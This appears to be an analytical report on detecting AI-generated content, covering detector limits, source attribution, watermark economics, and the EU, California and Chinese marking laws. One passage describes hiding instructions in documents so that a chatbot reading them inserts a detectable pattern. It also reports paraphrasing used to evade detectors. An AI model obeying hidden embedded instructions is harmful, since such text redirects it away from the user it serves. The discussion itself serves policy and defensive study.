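A detector's advantage is its true positive rate minus its false positive rate. A detector that flags everything, or flags at random, has an advantage of zero. The total variation distance between human and AI text is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that a human text falls in the set and the probability that an AI text does. A detector flags some set of texts, so its advantage cannot exceed that distance. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, note that a detector reaches this limit by flagging the texts that the AI is more likely than a person to write. Nobody can apply that rule perfectly, because nobody knows the exact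 probabilities.

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), by Sadasivan and colleagues, points out that a detector can catch more than 90% of AI text while flagging fewer than 1% of human texts only if the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.89. This distance shrinks as the distributions overlap more.

The limit also applies to a market with several models. Suppose model 1 writes a share s₁ of all AI text, model 2 writes s₂, and so on, and the distance between model 1 and human text is D₁. A given detector's true positive rate on the whole mixture is the average of its rates on each model, weighted by their shares. Its false positive rate is the same throughout, because the human texts don't change. Its advantage on the mixture is therefore the weighted average of its advantages on the individual models, and none of those can exceed that model's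 distance:

advantage on the mixture ≤ s₁D₁ + s₂D₂ + s₃D₃ + …

Mathematicians call this property convexity. A detector can reach the limit only if one rule is best for every model. The example below shows what happens when two models have opposite tendencies.

| Sentences in the text | People | Model A | Model B | Equal mixture of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly short | 25% | 5% | 65% | 35% |
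| Varied | 50% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Mostly long | 25% | 65% | 5% | 35% |

The best rule for detecting model A alone is to flag texts with mostly long sentences. It catches 65% of the AI texts and flags 25% of the human ones, an advantage of 40 points. Flagging texts with mostly short sentences works equally well against model B. The best rule for a mixture of texts from both models is to flag those with mostly short or mostly long sentences. It catches 70% of the AI texts but also flags 50% of the human ones, so the advantage falls to 20 points. If both models preferred long sentences, the advantage would stay at 40 points.

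More models therefore hurt a detector only when their writing differs from human writing in different ways. Today's chatbots seem to share many habits, and several studies cited by Desai and colleagues found that their writing is becoming more alike. That would explain why a single detector can catch 97% of the text from many models.

Detectors don't need suppliers to cooperate, but market shares still affect how well they work, and matter more when some models are much harder to detect than others. Suppose one provider's text has a distance of 0.97 from human writing, and all the other suppliers have tuned their models to write like people, with a distance of 0.1. If that provider has 91% of output, as in the first section's market, the limit is 0.91 × 0.97 + 0.09 × 0.1, or about 0.89. If it is instead one of ten suppliers with 10% each, the limit is about 0.19.

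Experiments can show that the distance is large but not that it is small. Pangram detected 97% of prompted literary passages with no false positives, which suggests a distance of around 0.97 or more for those passages. It detected only 3% of the fine-tuned passages, but a better detector might still find a difference.

Sadasivan and colleagues expected the distance between human and AI text to shrink as models improve, making detection harder. They estimated this distance for four sizes of GPT-2 and found the larger versions closer to human web text. So far, detection has not become harder for ordinary chatbot output. One likely reason is that GPT-2 only imitates web text, while chatbots are trained further to give polished and helpful answers. That training gives them a distinct style. Fine-tuning a model on one author's books pushes it back towards imitation, and the prediction has been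 much more accurate for such models.

### Longer texts and repeated samples

Chakraborty and colleagues replied that detection can still work when the distance between human and AI text is small, if the checker has enough text. Differences too weak to show up in one post add up over many posts by the same author.

Suppose a habit appears in 55% of a model's posts and 45% of people's posts. A checker that sees only one post can have an advantage of at most 10 percentage points. If it counts how many of an account's posts show the habit, the advantage rises to about 68 points with 100 posts and about 96 with 400. In general, if the gap between the two rates is halved, the checker needs about four times as many posts to get the same advantage.

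Pooling posts works for a suspected bot account, but it assumes that the same source wrote all the posts and that each one adds new evidence. The signal weakens if someone uses AI for one post in ten or switches between models with opposite writing patterns. The method can't be used on a single restaurant review, because there are no other posts to pool.

Repeated checks do harm if the checker judges each text separately. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, a student who writes 40 essays without AI has an 18% chance of having at least one flagged. Checking many essays helps only if the university considers all the results together, including the essays with no flag.

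### How many accusations are false

Suppose a shopping site has 100,000 product reviews and AI wrote 3,000 of them. In the Chicago audit, GPTZero wrongly flagged 2.4% of human product reviews and caught about 97% of the AI ones. On this site it would flag about 2,900 AI reviews and 2,300 human ones, so 44% of the flagged reviews would be human-written. Pangram wrongly flagged 0.5% of the same kind of review. It would flag nearly all of the AI reviews and 485 human ones, so 14% of the flagged reviews would be human-written.

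At a false positive rate of 0.01%, which Gemini 4 Carbon achieved in tests by Desai and colleagues, a detector would flag only about ten human reviews. But the documents in those tests averaged 751 words, while the human product reviews in Chicago averaged about 80, so a site should not assume it will get the lower rate on short reviews.

A detector's false positive rate also depends on which labels count as a detection. Pangram and GPTZero can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that both rarely labeled human essays "AI", but that GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold when its "mixed" labels and low-confidence results were also counted. A university that treats "mixed" as proof of cheating would therefore make many more false accusations than the advertised rate suggests.

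### Naming the model

Desai and colleagues also asked five models to name the source of texts that 34 models from 11 companies had written. They gave the five models no list of candidates. The table shows how often the answers were right.

| Model used as the detector | Right company, for text from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google | Right company, for text from the other eight | Right company, all texts | Right exact model, all texts |
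|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 59.9% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 49.7% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 44.8% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 22.6% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 11.1% | 0.0% |

The three best detectors almost always recognise text from the three largest companies and usually fail on the rest, so their accuracy depends on how much of the text each company supplies. If the three largest companies supplied 88.4% of the text, the same as their share of visits to chatbot websites, Fable 5.2 would name the right company about 92% of the time. If all eleven companies supplied equal amounts, it would be right about 53% of the time.

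Accuracy also falls when a detector must name the exact model rather than just the company. There were 11 possible companies and 34 possible models, and Fable 5.2 rarely identified the exact model even when it had the right company. Recent models seem to be the main difficulty. Opus 5.5 named the exact model for about half the texts from models released before mid-2025, but for none of the texts from the 24 models released in 2026. It could still recognise the company, even for two models released after Opus 5.5, probably because each company's style carries over between versions.

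When a detector can't recognize a text's true source, it usually names a company whose text it can recognize. A classifier that chooses from a fixed list has to do this if the true source isn't on the list. The models used as detectors in this experiment had no list, but they still tended to attribute text from unfamiliar open-weight models to Claude or GPT. They found few of Claude's usual distinguishing features in most of the texts they wrongly attributed to it.

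The mistakes about Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 have a different cause. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon attributed at least 89% of these models' texts to Claude, citing features that Claude's writing does have, such as dry wit. Fable 5.2 had correctly attributed 93% of the texts from an earlier model, Kimi K2.5, to Moonshot. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and Zhipu of training models on Claude's output, which could pass on Claude's style. The results fit that accusation but don't prove it.

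Such mix-ups could put the blame on the wrong company. Suppose that 80 of 1,000 AI texts come from Claude and 10 from Kimi K3 or GLM-5.3. Opus 5.5 would name Anthropic for about 78 of the 80 and 9 of the 10, so it would be right about 90% of the time when it named Anthropic. If the two Chinese models together wrote 80 texts instead of 10, that figure would fall to about 52%. The detector would be just as good as before, but more of the texts would come from models that write like Claude.

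A pattern detector can't tell which host ran an open-weight model, because companies that run the same weights with the same settings produce output with the same pattern. Only the host's own mark or log could identify the host.

The same technique can also identify human authors. With a similar prompt, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 55% of about 15,000 anonymous reviews that a machine learning conference had received in 2020 and never published. A platform that sends its users' posts to such a model to check for AI-generated text could also learn who wrote the human posts.

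### The Code's judgement that detection was not mature

In June 2026, the drafters of the EU Code of Practice judged pattern detection too immature to meet the AI Act's requirement that technical solutions be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. They made it an optional way for signatories to find their own content after someone has removed the marks. Puccetti similarly recommends detectors as a possible complement to watermarks and metadata for text from general-purpose chatbots.

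Friedl (2026), in Verfassungsblog's *The Problems with “General Purpose AI Detectability”*, agrees that pattern detectors are less reliable than marks, but argues that the Code "prematurely discounts" the detectors. When people strip or avoid marks, a pattern detector may be the only tool left. Friedl proposes that large providers share responsibility for building detectors, because they know best the patterns their own models produce.

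For long English prose, the drafters' judgement now looks out of date. A 97% detection rate with 0.01% false positives is better on both measures than OpenAI reported for its text watermark, textGrain. Pattern detectors also meet the interoperability requirement almost by default, because they don't depend on who made the content.

The case is weaker for robustness. Desai and colleagues measured false positives only on English text, and a pattern detector's false positive rate is known only for the kinds of text it has been tested on. Nobody has yet published an answer to the 3% detection rate on fine-tuned passages. For images, the Community Forensics results support the drafters.

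Signatories may restrict results to verified experts, which makes it harder to practise evading a detector. In 2023 experiments by Sadasivan and colleagues, a classifier caught every passage from a GPT-2 model at a 1% false positive rate. It caught about 92% after one automatic paraphrase, and 80% when the evader tried ten paraphrases and kept the one the classifier scored lowest.

But restricting access to detectors no longer achieves much for text, because anyone can ask a leading chatbot whether a document is AI-generated. At standard prices, checking 1,000 documents cost $27 with GPT-6.1 Sol and $376 with Pangram. Using chatbots as detectors also brings back some of the dependence on providers that pattern detectors were supposed to avoid. The best open-weight model in the tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro, judged prose correctly 83% of the time, compared with 93% to 94% for the leading closed models.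 Anyone who wants the most accurate general-purpose model therefore has to send the text to Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, which may also have produced it.

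## What makes suppliers mark their output: competition, agreement and law

Signed metadata, watermarks and generation logs cost a company money and mainly benefit third parties, such as teachers and newspapers, and some of its customers would rather it didn't use them.

### The cost of marking alone

In August 2024 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had built a watermark for ChatGPT's text that had been ready for about a year but not released. In an OpenAI survey, nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI added watermarks and a rival did not. But another survey for OpenAI found that people worldwide favoured a tool for detecting AI text by four to one.

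*Position* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) lists this competitive risk among four barriers to watermarking text. The others are deciding who controls the detector, marks that are easy to remove, and unfairness to people who use AI only to polish their own writing.

Suppose companies A and B each earn 50 points a year. Marking is worth 2 points to a company after costs, perhaps because it can use the mark to keep its own output out of its training data. But if only one company marks, 20% of its customers move to the other. The table shows what each company earns in each case.

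| | B marks | B doesn't mark |
|---|---|---|
| A marks | A 52, B 52 | A 42, B 60 |
| A doesn't mark | A 60, B 42 | A 50, B 50 |

A earns 8 points more by not marking, whatever B does. The same is true for B, so neither marks and each earns 50 points, although each would earn 52 if both marked.

A fine can change this if it is large enough. A will mark everywhere only if it expects that refusing would lose it more than 8 points, which is 16% of its revenue. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 of the EU's AI Act is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and small companies face lower limits.

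The EU's rule is easier to enforce than that comparison suggests, because a company can comply by marking only what it supplies in the EU. If 15% of A's customers are there, marking for them alone costs A 1.2 points, while the maximum fine is 1.5 points. A will therefore mark only in the EU if it thinks the chance of the full fine is at least 80%. OpenAI marks ChatGPT's text only in the EU, though it may have other reasons for doing so.

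An agreement to mark output is harder to maintain when there are more providers. The next table keeps the market at 100 points, divided equally among the providers. It assumes that all but one of them mark their output, and that 20% of their customers move to the one that doesn't.

| Number of providers | Usual revenue of each | Revenue of the one that doesn't mark | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 60 | 20% |
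| 10 | 10 | 28 | 180% |
| 50 | 2 | 21.6 | 980% |

A company that marks alone loses the same 20% of its customers in every row. But the gain from refusing when everyone else marks grows with the number of providers, because the holdout collects customers from all the others. Even if only EU customers count, a lone holdout among ten providers gains 27% of its usual revenue, nine times the 3% fine. These gains are upper limits, because a second holdout would split them and a small company might not have enough computers to serve so many new customers.

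An unmarked open-weight model can make even a two-company agreement to mark unprofitable. Suppose A and B both mark, and 5% of their customers leave to run an open-weight model at home. Each company loses 2.5 from these departures and gains 2 from marking, so it earns 49.5 instead of the 50 it would earn if neither marked. The companies then have no commercial reason to agree, and only a law or public pressure would make them mark.

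All of these results depend on how many customers leave. If fewer than 4% leave, marking is worth more to A than the customers it loses, so A marks its output even if no other supplier does.

Companies that agree to mark their output also need to know whether their rivals are keeping the agreement. Anyone can check a signed file, but Anthropic cannot use its own key to detect OpenAI's text watermark. Regulators can check signatories' watermarks because the EU Code of Practice guarantees them free access to every signatory's detector.

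### Marks that benefit the supplier

Liu and colleagues doubt that regulation alone will bring wide adoption, because laws stop at borders and people can run open-weight models locally. They look for uses that benefit the company adding the mark. These include filtering training data, as in the example above, and proving that a competitor trained its model on the company's output, since some text watermarks carry over into a model trained on marked text. Customers can benefit too. A university could have a provider put a hidden mark in summaries of restricted documents to trace leaks.

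None of these uses requires the company to give outsiders a detector, so customers have little reason to leave. But a mark that only its owner can find doesn't help a stranger who wants to trace a paragraph, and it doesn't satisfy the AI Act. William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that providers must also make a means of detection available to people who come across the content, which is the feature most likely to worry customers.

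Google's experience suggests that watermarking alone drives away few users. Google was watermarking Gemini's text well before any EU requirement applied, and Gemini is still the second most visited chatbot. Most of its users probably never knew about the watermark.

Liu and colleagues also propose a scheme that needs no action by the model's supplier. A scientific conference's organiser hides an instruction in each paper sent to reviewers. If a reviewer pastes the paper into a chatbot, the chatbot follows the instruction and writes a pattern into the review, which the organiser can detect. This could work with any number of suppliers, and even with a model the reviewer runs at home, but only when the person checking the text also supplied the document. Companies also train chatbots to ignore hidden instructions, because attackers use them too.

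### Did customers leave Claude?

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that it was adding a watermark to comply with EU law, and that it would apply the mark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it by region. The announcement was a rare test of whether people switch suppliers. Anthropic also told customers that other large developers had signed the same Code and would add their own watermarks. A company would want to give that reassurance if it feared losing customers by going first.

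According to Subscription Insider's *Claude Users Cancel Paid Subscriptions Over New AI Watermark* (2026), Business Insider found dozens of posts on X by people who said they had cancelled their Claude subscriptions, and interviewed four of them. One had been paying for Claude Max, which starts at $100 a month. A hundred cancellations at that price would cost Anthropic only about $10,000 a month. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had seen no overall increase in cancellations.

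Claude users who objected to its watermark mostly feared what others would conclude from it. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Explains Its Watermark System as Some Claude Users Loudly Revolt* notes that some admitted they did not want clients or teachers to detect AI work. Others had a better complaint, such as Arturo Villarroya, who works in public policy and worried that the mark would appear on original writing that Claude had only translated or spell-checked. A Chinese retelling of the interviews, 凤凰网's *Anthropic水印计划引发争议 Claude用户取消订阅、考虑中国模型* (2026), says that Villarroya was moving to Cursor and xAI's Grok 4.6 for programming. That switch did little to avoid the watermark, since computer code carries little of it.

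The posts are weak evidence about Anthropic's customers as a whole. Gizmodo points out that people often announce on X that they are leaving AI companies, and that some who cancelled also blamed a newspaper article about the family of Anthropic's chief executive. Anthropic's statement is also limited, because it covers only the first few days and the company had an interest in sounding calm. At first, only new models had the watermark, so customers who disliked it could keep using an older Claude model.

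There is no evidence of wider switching in August or since Anthropic extended the watermark to its older models. The nearly 30% who told OpenAI they would use ChatGPT less were answering a hypothetical question, and using a product less is a smaller step than cancelling it. What Anthropic reported is consistent with a loss below the 4% in the example above, but also with a slow loss that had not yet appeared. Even a small loss matters for tracing because the few who leave may be the people an investigator most wants to trace, as the displacement formula showed.

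Platforms could increase the incentive to switch to tools that don't mark their output. Axios reports that Snap has stopped promoting AI-generated video in its main feed. If platforms use marks to decide which posts to demote, creators who use a marked tool will lose viewers to creators who use an unmarked one. Pattern detectors reduce the incentive, because changing supplier doesn't help much if the detector recognises every chatbot's prose. Substack has built Pangram's detector into its service, so it could still detect the text of a writer who left Claude for an unmarked chatbot.

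### Whom EU law binds

Article 50 of the AI Act applies to providers of AI systems. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises the definition of a provider as anyone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. Releasing a model is different from releasing a system because, according to the Act's introductory text, a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become a system.

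Suppose a developer publishes the weights of an image model. A hosting company runs the model and sells access to it, and a small firm uses that access to build a greeting-card app. Someone else downloads the weights and makes pictures at home.

A developer that publishes only a model's weights has no duty to mark its output. The European Commission's July 2026 guidelines encourage such developers to build marks into their models but do not require it. If the developer also publishes a ready-to-use program, it provides a system, and the duty applies even under a free licence. William Fry's *Part 1* (2026), written about the draft guidelines, says that open-source AI systems remain fully subject to Article 50.

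The greeting-card company provides a system under its own name and must make sure that its pictures carry marks. It can rely on marks that the developer or host added, but it stays responsible for showing that it complies. Stephenson Harwood, another law firm, adds that the company must show that the marking works.

The law is less clear about hosting companies. The Act's introductory text lists access through an API, the connection that lets one program call another, as a way of putting a model on the market. A host that sells only this kind of access may therefore count as supplying a model, which would leave the duty to mark output with its customers. This would fit how OpenAI and Mistral treat businesses that call their models from their own software. Both leave the text watermark off unless the business switches it on. In the hypothetical market of 100 images, hosts could mark 30. If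 this reading is right, EU law does not require them to, and the duty falls on the far more numerous companies that build apps on their services.

Nobody has to put a machine-readable mark on pictures that a home user makes with a model's bare weights, but the home user may still have to label some of them. People who use AI must visibly disclose deepfakes unless the use is purely personal. That exception is narrow under the draft guidelines. According to William Fry, it would not cover someone who posts a deepfake of a local politician on social media to criticise the politician's decisions.

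Barnes & Thornburg, a US law firm, says that a company that only uses a chatbot such as Claude to write its own documents need not add a watermark, because the duty to mark Claude's text belongs to Anthropic. The company may still have to give readers a visible disclosure, which an invisible mark doesn't provide.

#### Relying on somebody else's mark

An app maker can break its supplier's mark without noticing. Anthropic warns that text from six of its older models, including Claude Opus 4.6, may not reliably carry the watermark if a customer changes certain settings, such as the temperature, which controls how varied the model's word choices are. A firm that raised the temperature to get livelier product descriptions could publish unmarked text while believing that Anthropic had marked it. Anthropic gives some business customers access to its detector so that they can check their own output,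 and advises companies that build on Claude to assess their own duties.

William Fry recommends that app makers get their suppliers to promise by contract that the marks are present and will last. A firm that uses one model can manage this. A firm that sends each request to whichever model is cheapest, perhaps through a service like OpenRouter, would need evidence for every model it might use. Marking the finished output itself would probably be simpler for that firm. This is easy for images, but a text watermark has to be added as the model writes.

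#### What the duty leaves out

The guidelines exclude some kinds of output altogether, including single words, image captions and source code, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss (2026). William Fry and Stephenson Harwood also list translations. Anthropic watermarks translations anyway, because Claude chooses every word of them. If it had a reliable way to tell translations from other writing, it could probably have left them unmarked without breaking the law, and so avoided one of Villarroya's complaints.

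The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) do not bind courts. A cover note said they would apply only after the Commission had formally adopted them in all language versions. The duties in the Act applied from 2 August regardless. By 5 November the Commission was describing the guidelines as adopted and offering them in 23 languages.

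#### What changed on 2 December

Generative systems that were on the EU market before 2 August 2026 have had to mark their output since 2 December 2026, as newer systems already did. Content generated before 2 August doesn't need a mark added afterwards, so people still won't be able to infer anything from a missing mark on older material.

The deadline also reduced the number of chatbots that can lawfully leave long text unmarked. In September, a person in Germany who disliked Claude's watermark could switch to an older chatbot whose provider had no duty to mark yet. Now any chatbot on the EU market should mark long text, whether or not its provider has signed the Code. The provider of an app built on an old open-weight model has the same duty, even though the model itself may have no watermark built in. The bare weights remain available to anyone who can run them.

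Some companies may not have complied with the rule on time. National authorities supervise it, but they have to find providers before they can question them. A regulator can easily write to OpenAI, but would have much more trouble finding a thousand small apps built on open-weight models.

### Who signed the Code, and who did not

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the duty to mark applies whether or not a company signs. For signatories, regulators will concentrate on whether the company has done what the Code says, and may treat its efforts as a reason to reduce a fine. Companies that don't sign have to show that their own measures are just as good, typically by comparing them with the Code point by point, and can expect more requests for information.

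About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, roughly half of them small or recently founded. By 18 November the European Commission listed 266 signatories, 103 of which had signed the section for providers. The 103 include Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha.

Seven large suppliers were missing from the list:

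- xAI, which makes Grok;
- the image companies Midjourney and Stability AI;
- the Chinese companies Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

Some companies that had not signed still mark their output. ByteDance marks content from its own tools, and ElevenLabs uses Google's SynthID. Adobe had not signed either, although it is a leading supporter of signed metadata. All of these companies must follow Article 50 for any system they provide in the EU. But regulators and journalists cannot rely on them for what signatories have promised, such as free access for fact-checkers and a detector that works alongside others by February 2027.

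The size of the gap depends on which market one measures. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, all from signatories, had about 88% of visits to chatbot websites in spring 2026, while DeepSeek and Grok together had about 7%. On phones, Grok alone had 15%. Of the thirteen large companies whose detectors Indicator and WITNESS looked for in August, only six had signed by November: Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Synthesia.

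The signatories also include few developers of the strongest open-weight language models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and Zhipu, which makes GLM-5.2, had not signed. A developer that signed could promise to help the companies that host its models, but the developers whose models many hosts run have made no such promise under the Code.

Signatories do not necessarily mark all their output. The three largest chatbots all come from signatories, but the earlier estimate put the findable share of chatbot text at only about 21%. One reason is that signatories apply the same agreement differently. OpenAI, for example, decided to mark ChatGPT's text only in the EU. Signatories can therefore still compete for customers who dislike marks by marking as little as the agreement allows.

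### California: large companies and model-hosting sites

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), as amended by AB 853, requires companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, and to offer a free detection tool. It does not cover text. A company that breaks the law can owe $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

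The threshold makes coverage depend on how many suppliers share the market. Suppose image generators have 30 million monthly users, each using only one generator. If three companies have 10 million users each, the law covers all three. If fifty companies have 600,000 each, it covers none of them, although people make just as many images. A threshold spares small firms the cost of marking, but it also creates the unmarked alternatives that make large firms reluctant to mark.

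California requires a large provider that licenses its system to other companies to make them agree by contract to keep the system able to add the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has removed that ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. This suits a provider with a few dozen business customers whose names it knows, but not a developer whose model anyone can download, since that developer doesn't know who has a copy. Some common open licences, including Apache 2.0, are also irrevocable.

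From January 2027, AB 853 adds duties for other companies. Websites that offer models for download must not knowingly offer a generative system that doesn't add the disclosures, and large social media platforms must look for provenance data. Makers of cameras and phones have duties from January 2028.

The rule for download sites is the most direct attempt in any of these laws to deal with many small developers. Hugging Face alone offers thousands of image models, and requiring one website to act is easier than finding all their developers. The word "knowingly" weakens the rule because a site may not have tested what each model does. It is also unclear what a set of weights must do to comply. If separate watermarking code like that published with the FLUX models is enough, a site could comply while offering models whose marking step any user can delete.

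### China: services, platforms and app stores

Since 1 September 2025, China's labelling rules have required companies that offer AI generation to the public to add a visible label to content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. The rules encourage watermarks but don't require them. If a customer asks for output without the visible label, the provider can supply it but must make the customer responsible for labelling it and keep a record of the customer for at least six months.

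The rules also apply to platforms where people post. A platform must check each file's metadata and tell viewers if it identifies the post as AI-generated. If there is no such metadata but the user declares that AI made the post, the platform must label it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither such metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of AI, it must label the post as suspected AI-generated content.

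This helps when there are many suppliers, because the platform sees the post whoever made it. The third group even includes pictures from a model on a home computer, but finding them relies on pattern detectors, which the EU Code's drafters judged immature. A detector with a 1% false positive rate would label 10,000 of every million posts made without AI as suspected.

App stores are the third point of control. When a developer submits an app, the store must ask whether the app generates content with AI and, if so, check its labelling materials. A few stores can therefore screen thousands of small generators before anyone installs them. This check doesn't cover websites or programs that people download directly.

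Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot must follow these rules for their public services in China, although none had signed the European Code. The rules don't help someone checking a pasted paragraph, because the metadata stays behind in the file and the writer can delete the visible label.

The table compares what the three sets of rules require at each link between a model and a reader.

| Link | EU, under Article 50 | California | China |
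|---|---|---|---|
| Companies that offer a generator | Must mark, whatever their size | Must mark images, video and audio if they have over a million monthly users | Must label, if they serve the public |
| Developers that release only weights | Encouraged to mark | Licence terms, for companies over the threshold | No specific duty |
| Sites that offer models for download | No marking duty | Must not knowingly offer systems that don't mark, from 2027 | No specific duty |
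| App stores | No marking duty | No marking duty | Must check generator apps |
| Social media platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must look for provenance data if large, from 2027 | Must check posts and label them |

The EU places its main duty on the part of the supply chain with the most companies. This gives the law the widest coverage, since even a two-person firm must mark its output, but regulators also have the most firms to find. California and China rely more on a few large intermediaries that many small suppliers have to use.

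### Whether the law should bind open releases

Supporters of a duty on open-weight developers can point to the gap in Article 50. One developer's model may run on forty hosts and inside thousands of apps. If the law made that developer build a durable mark into the weights, the mark would cover all of them, including people at home who never think about marks. Companies that mark their output would also lose fewer customers, because fewer unmarked models would be available. In the example of A and B, the 5% who left for an open-weight model made a profitable agreement unprofitable.

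In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Beyond Watermarks* (2024), Kevin Klyman and Renée DiResta argue against requiring watermarks in all generative models. People who adapt a model can remove its watermarking, which in the image generator Stable Diffusion took deleting one line of code. Models that don't watermark their output will stay available from countries that don't require it. Klyman and DiResta also worry that if the public comes to expect a mark on AI content, a propagandist with an unmarked model will find it easier to pass off a fake as real.

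They accept that watermarks create friction for the average user and will probably reduce the volume of manipulative content. That weakens the argument that a duty is pointless because nobody can enforce it on a home computer. A legal duty on developers changes the model people download, so it affects anyone who uses that model unmodified, without inspections of home computers. Compressing a model to fit a home computer leaves a mark in its weights almost intact.

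The objection about adaptation is stronger, because fine-tuning a model for ordinary purposes weakens the mark too. If the law required adapted models to keep their marks, someone could break the law just by improving a model's German. To add the watermark again, they would need the developer's secret key or a key and detector of their own. A law that bound only the original developer would avoid this problem but leave much of the output from adapted models without a reliable mark.

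A legal duty to mark output might push the market towards large firms because complying has fixed costs. Suppose that building a durable mark, running a detector and taking legal advice costs €200,000 a year. That is 0.02% of revenue for a company that earns €1 billion and 20% for one that earns €1 million. Some small developers would stop releasing models, leaving supply more concentrated. This would make tracing easier, but people who use open-weight models for ordinary purposes would have fewer to choose from. People who want unmarked output could keep using the copies they already have.

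Klyman and DiResta would rather regulate the harms, such as nonconsensual sexual images, and hold platforms responsible for helping people make synthetic child abuse imagery. They also suggest that developers plant in each model a secret identifier that survives further training. A developer could then recognise its own model behind a service that had stripped the watermark, though this would not help to trace individual pictures.

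Requiring hosts to add watermarks avoids most of these objections. Regulators can find hosts more easily than home users, and the hosts' watermarks don't stop anyone from adapting the model. As in the hypothetical market of 100 images, this rule would also mark far more images than building marks into the weights. Some customers would move to hosts in countries without the rule, but closed providers already face that risk. A country that regulates the greeting-card app but not the company running its image model is regulating the one that is harder to supervise.

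## The four schemes compared in three example markets

The benefit of a marking rule for hosts and the harm from one large company's refusal both depend on who produces the AI content. The three markets below are invented, and their figures are not measurements.

| Market | Providers | Third-party hosts | Local inference | AI content that gets a mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a few large providers | 95%, all marked | none | 5%, unmarked | 95% |
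| B: large providers, some hosts | 70%, all marked | 15%, half marked | 15%, unmarked | 77.5% |
| C: many suppliers | 50%, half marked | 20%, a quarter marked | 30%, unmarked | 30% |

If the marks are watermarks and detectors find 90% of them, coverage is about 86% in A, 70% in B and 27% in C. If AI made 30% of the items in a pool, the formula from the section on coverage gives an item with no detectable watermark a 6% chance of being AI-made in A, 11% in B and 24% in C. A checker who finds no watermark in C learns very little, because the chance was 30% before the check.

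The 90% rate is reasonable for content that people share mostly intact. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) lists detection above 99% for Google's image watermark after common edits, and OpenAI reported 80% to 95% for its text watermark on passages of 200 to 400 tokens. The rate can be much lower after heavier alteration. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* tested open watermarks after dozens of alterations, including heavy crops, overlays and changes of pitch. Detectors found the mark in 92% of altered video copies and 62% of image copies, but in only 24% of audio copies. At that rate, coverage of audio in market A would be 23%, lower than the 27% that market C reaches with a good watermark.

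Outsiders can't easily check the rates companies report. Nemecek and colleagues note that Article 50 requires neither a shared test protocol nor an independent audit. The coverage figures also assume that the checker can run every supplier's detector, but when Indicator searched in August, it found no public detector for several large companies. If a checker can use detectors for only half of the marked content, every coverage figure halves.

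### All four schemes side by side

For signed metadata, suppose the suppliers who watermark also sign their files. A checker with an original file from one of them can then read its record. After someone posts the file on social media, the record helps only if the platform reads it. In Indicator's March 2026 audit, YouTube labelled about half of the AI test items, the middle result among the five platforms, so the table uses 50%. The rate varies widely between suppliers because platforms read some companies' records better than others'.

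For logs, suppose that the providers who mark their output also keep a log that the checker may search, and that hosts store nothing because they have promised customers not to. The assumed detection rate is 80%, the 2023 experiment's result for Wikipedia passages in its largest log. This is lower than the 90% for watermarks because those passages had been reworded, which weakens watermarks too.

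Pattern detectors need separate rows for text and images. For long English prose, the best ones caught 97% of AI text with almost no false positives. Image detectors are much weaker on recent generators. *AIGI-26* (2026) tested several, and the best was 80% accurate for OpenAI's GPT-Image 2 but only 63% for Google's Nano Banana 2 and 60% for FLUX.2. It averaged about 70% over seven generators, so the table assumes that an image detector catches 70% of AI images and wrongly flags 30% of real ones.

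Each cell gives the share of AI content that the scheme finds. The figure in brackets is the chance that an item the scheme doesn't flag is AI-made, assuming AI made 30% of the pool.

| Scheme | Market A | Market B | Market C | Who must cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark | 86% (6%) | 70% (11%) | 27% (24%) | Providers and hosts, to add it; whoever holds each key, to check it |
| Signed metadata, original file | 95% (2%) | 78% (9%) | 30% (23%) | Providers and hosts |
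| Signed metadata, after posting | 48% (18%) | 39% (21%) | 15% (27%) | Providers, hosts and the social media platform |
| Generation log | 76% (9%) | 56% (16%) | 20% (26%) | Providers, to store output and answer searches |
| Pattern detector, long English prose | 97% (1%) | 97% (1%) | 97% (1%) | No supplier |
| Pattern detector, images | 70% (16%) | 70% (16%) | 70% (16%) | No supplier |

For long English prose, a good pattern detector matches or beats every other scheme in all three markets, and in market C it finds more than three times as much AI text as watermarks do. Its false positive rate may be higher on new text than on benchmarks, though. Desai and colleagues ran leading chatbots on news articles published after the models' release, and the chatbots flagged 0.5% to 5% of the articles that Pangram classified as human. Some of those articles may really have been AI-written. If they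 were all human and the false positive rate were 5%, about one in nine flags in the example pool would be wrong.

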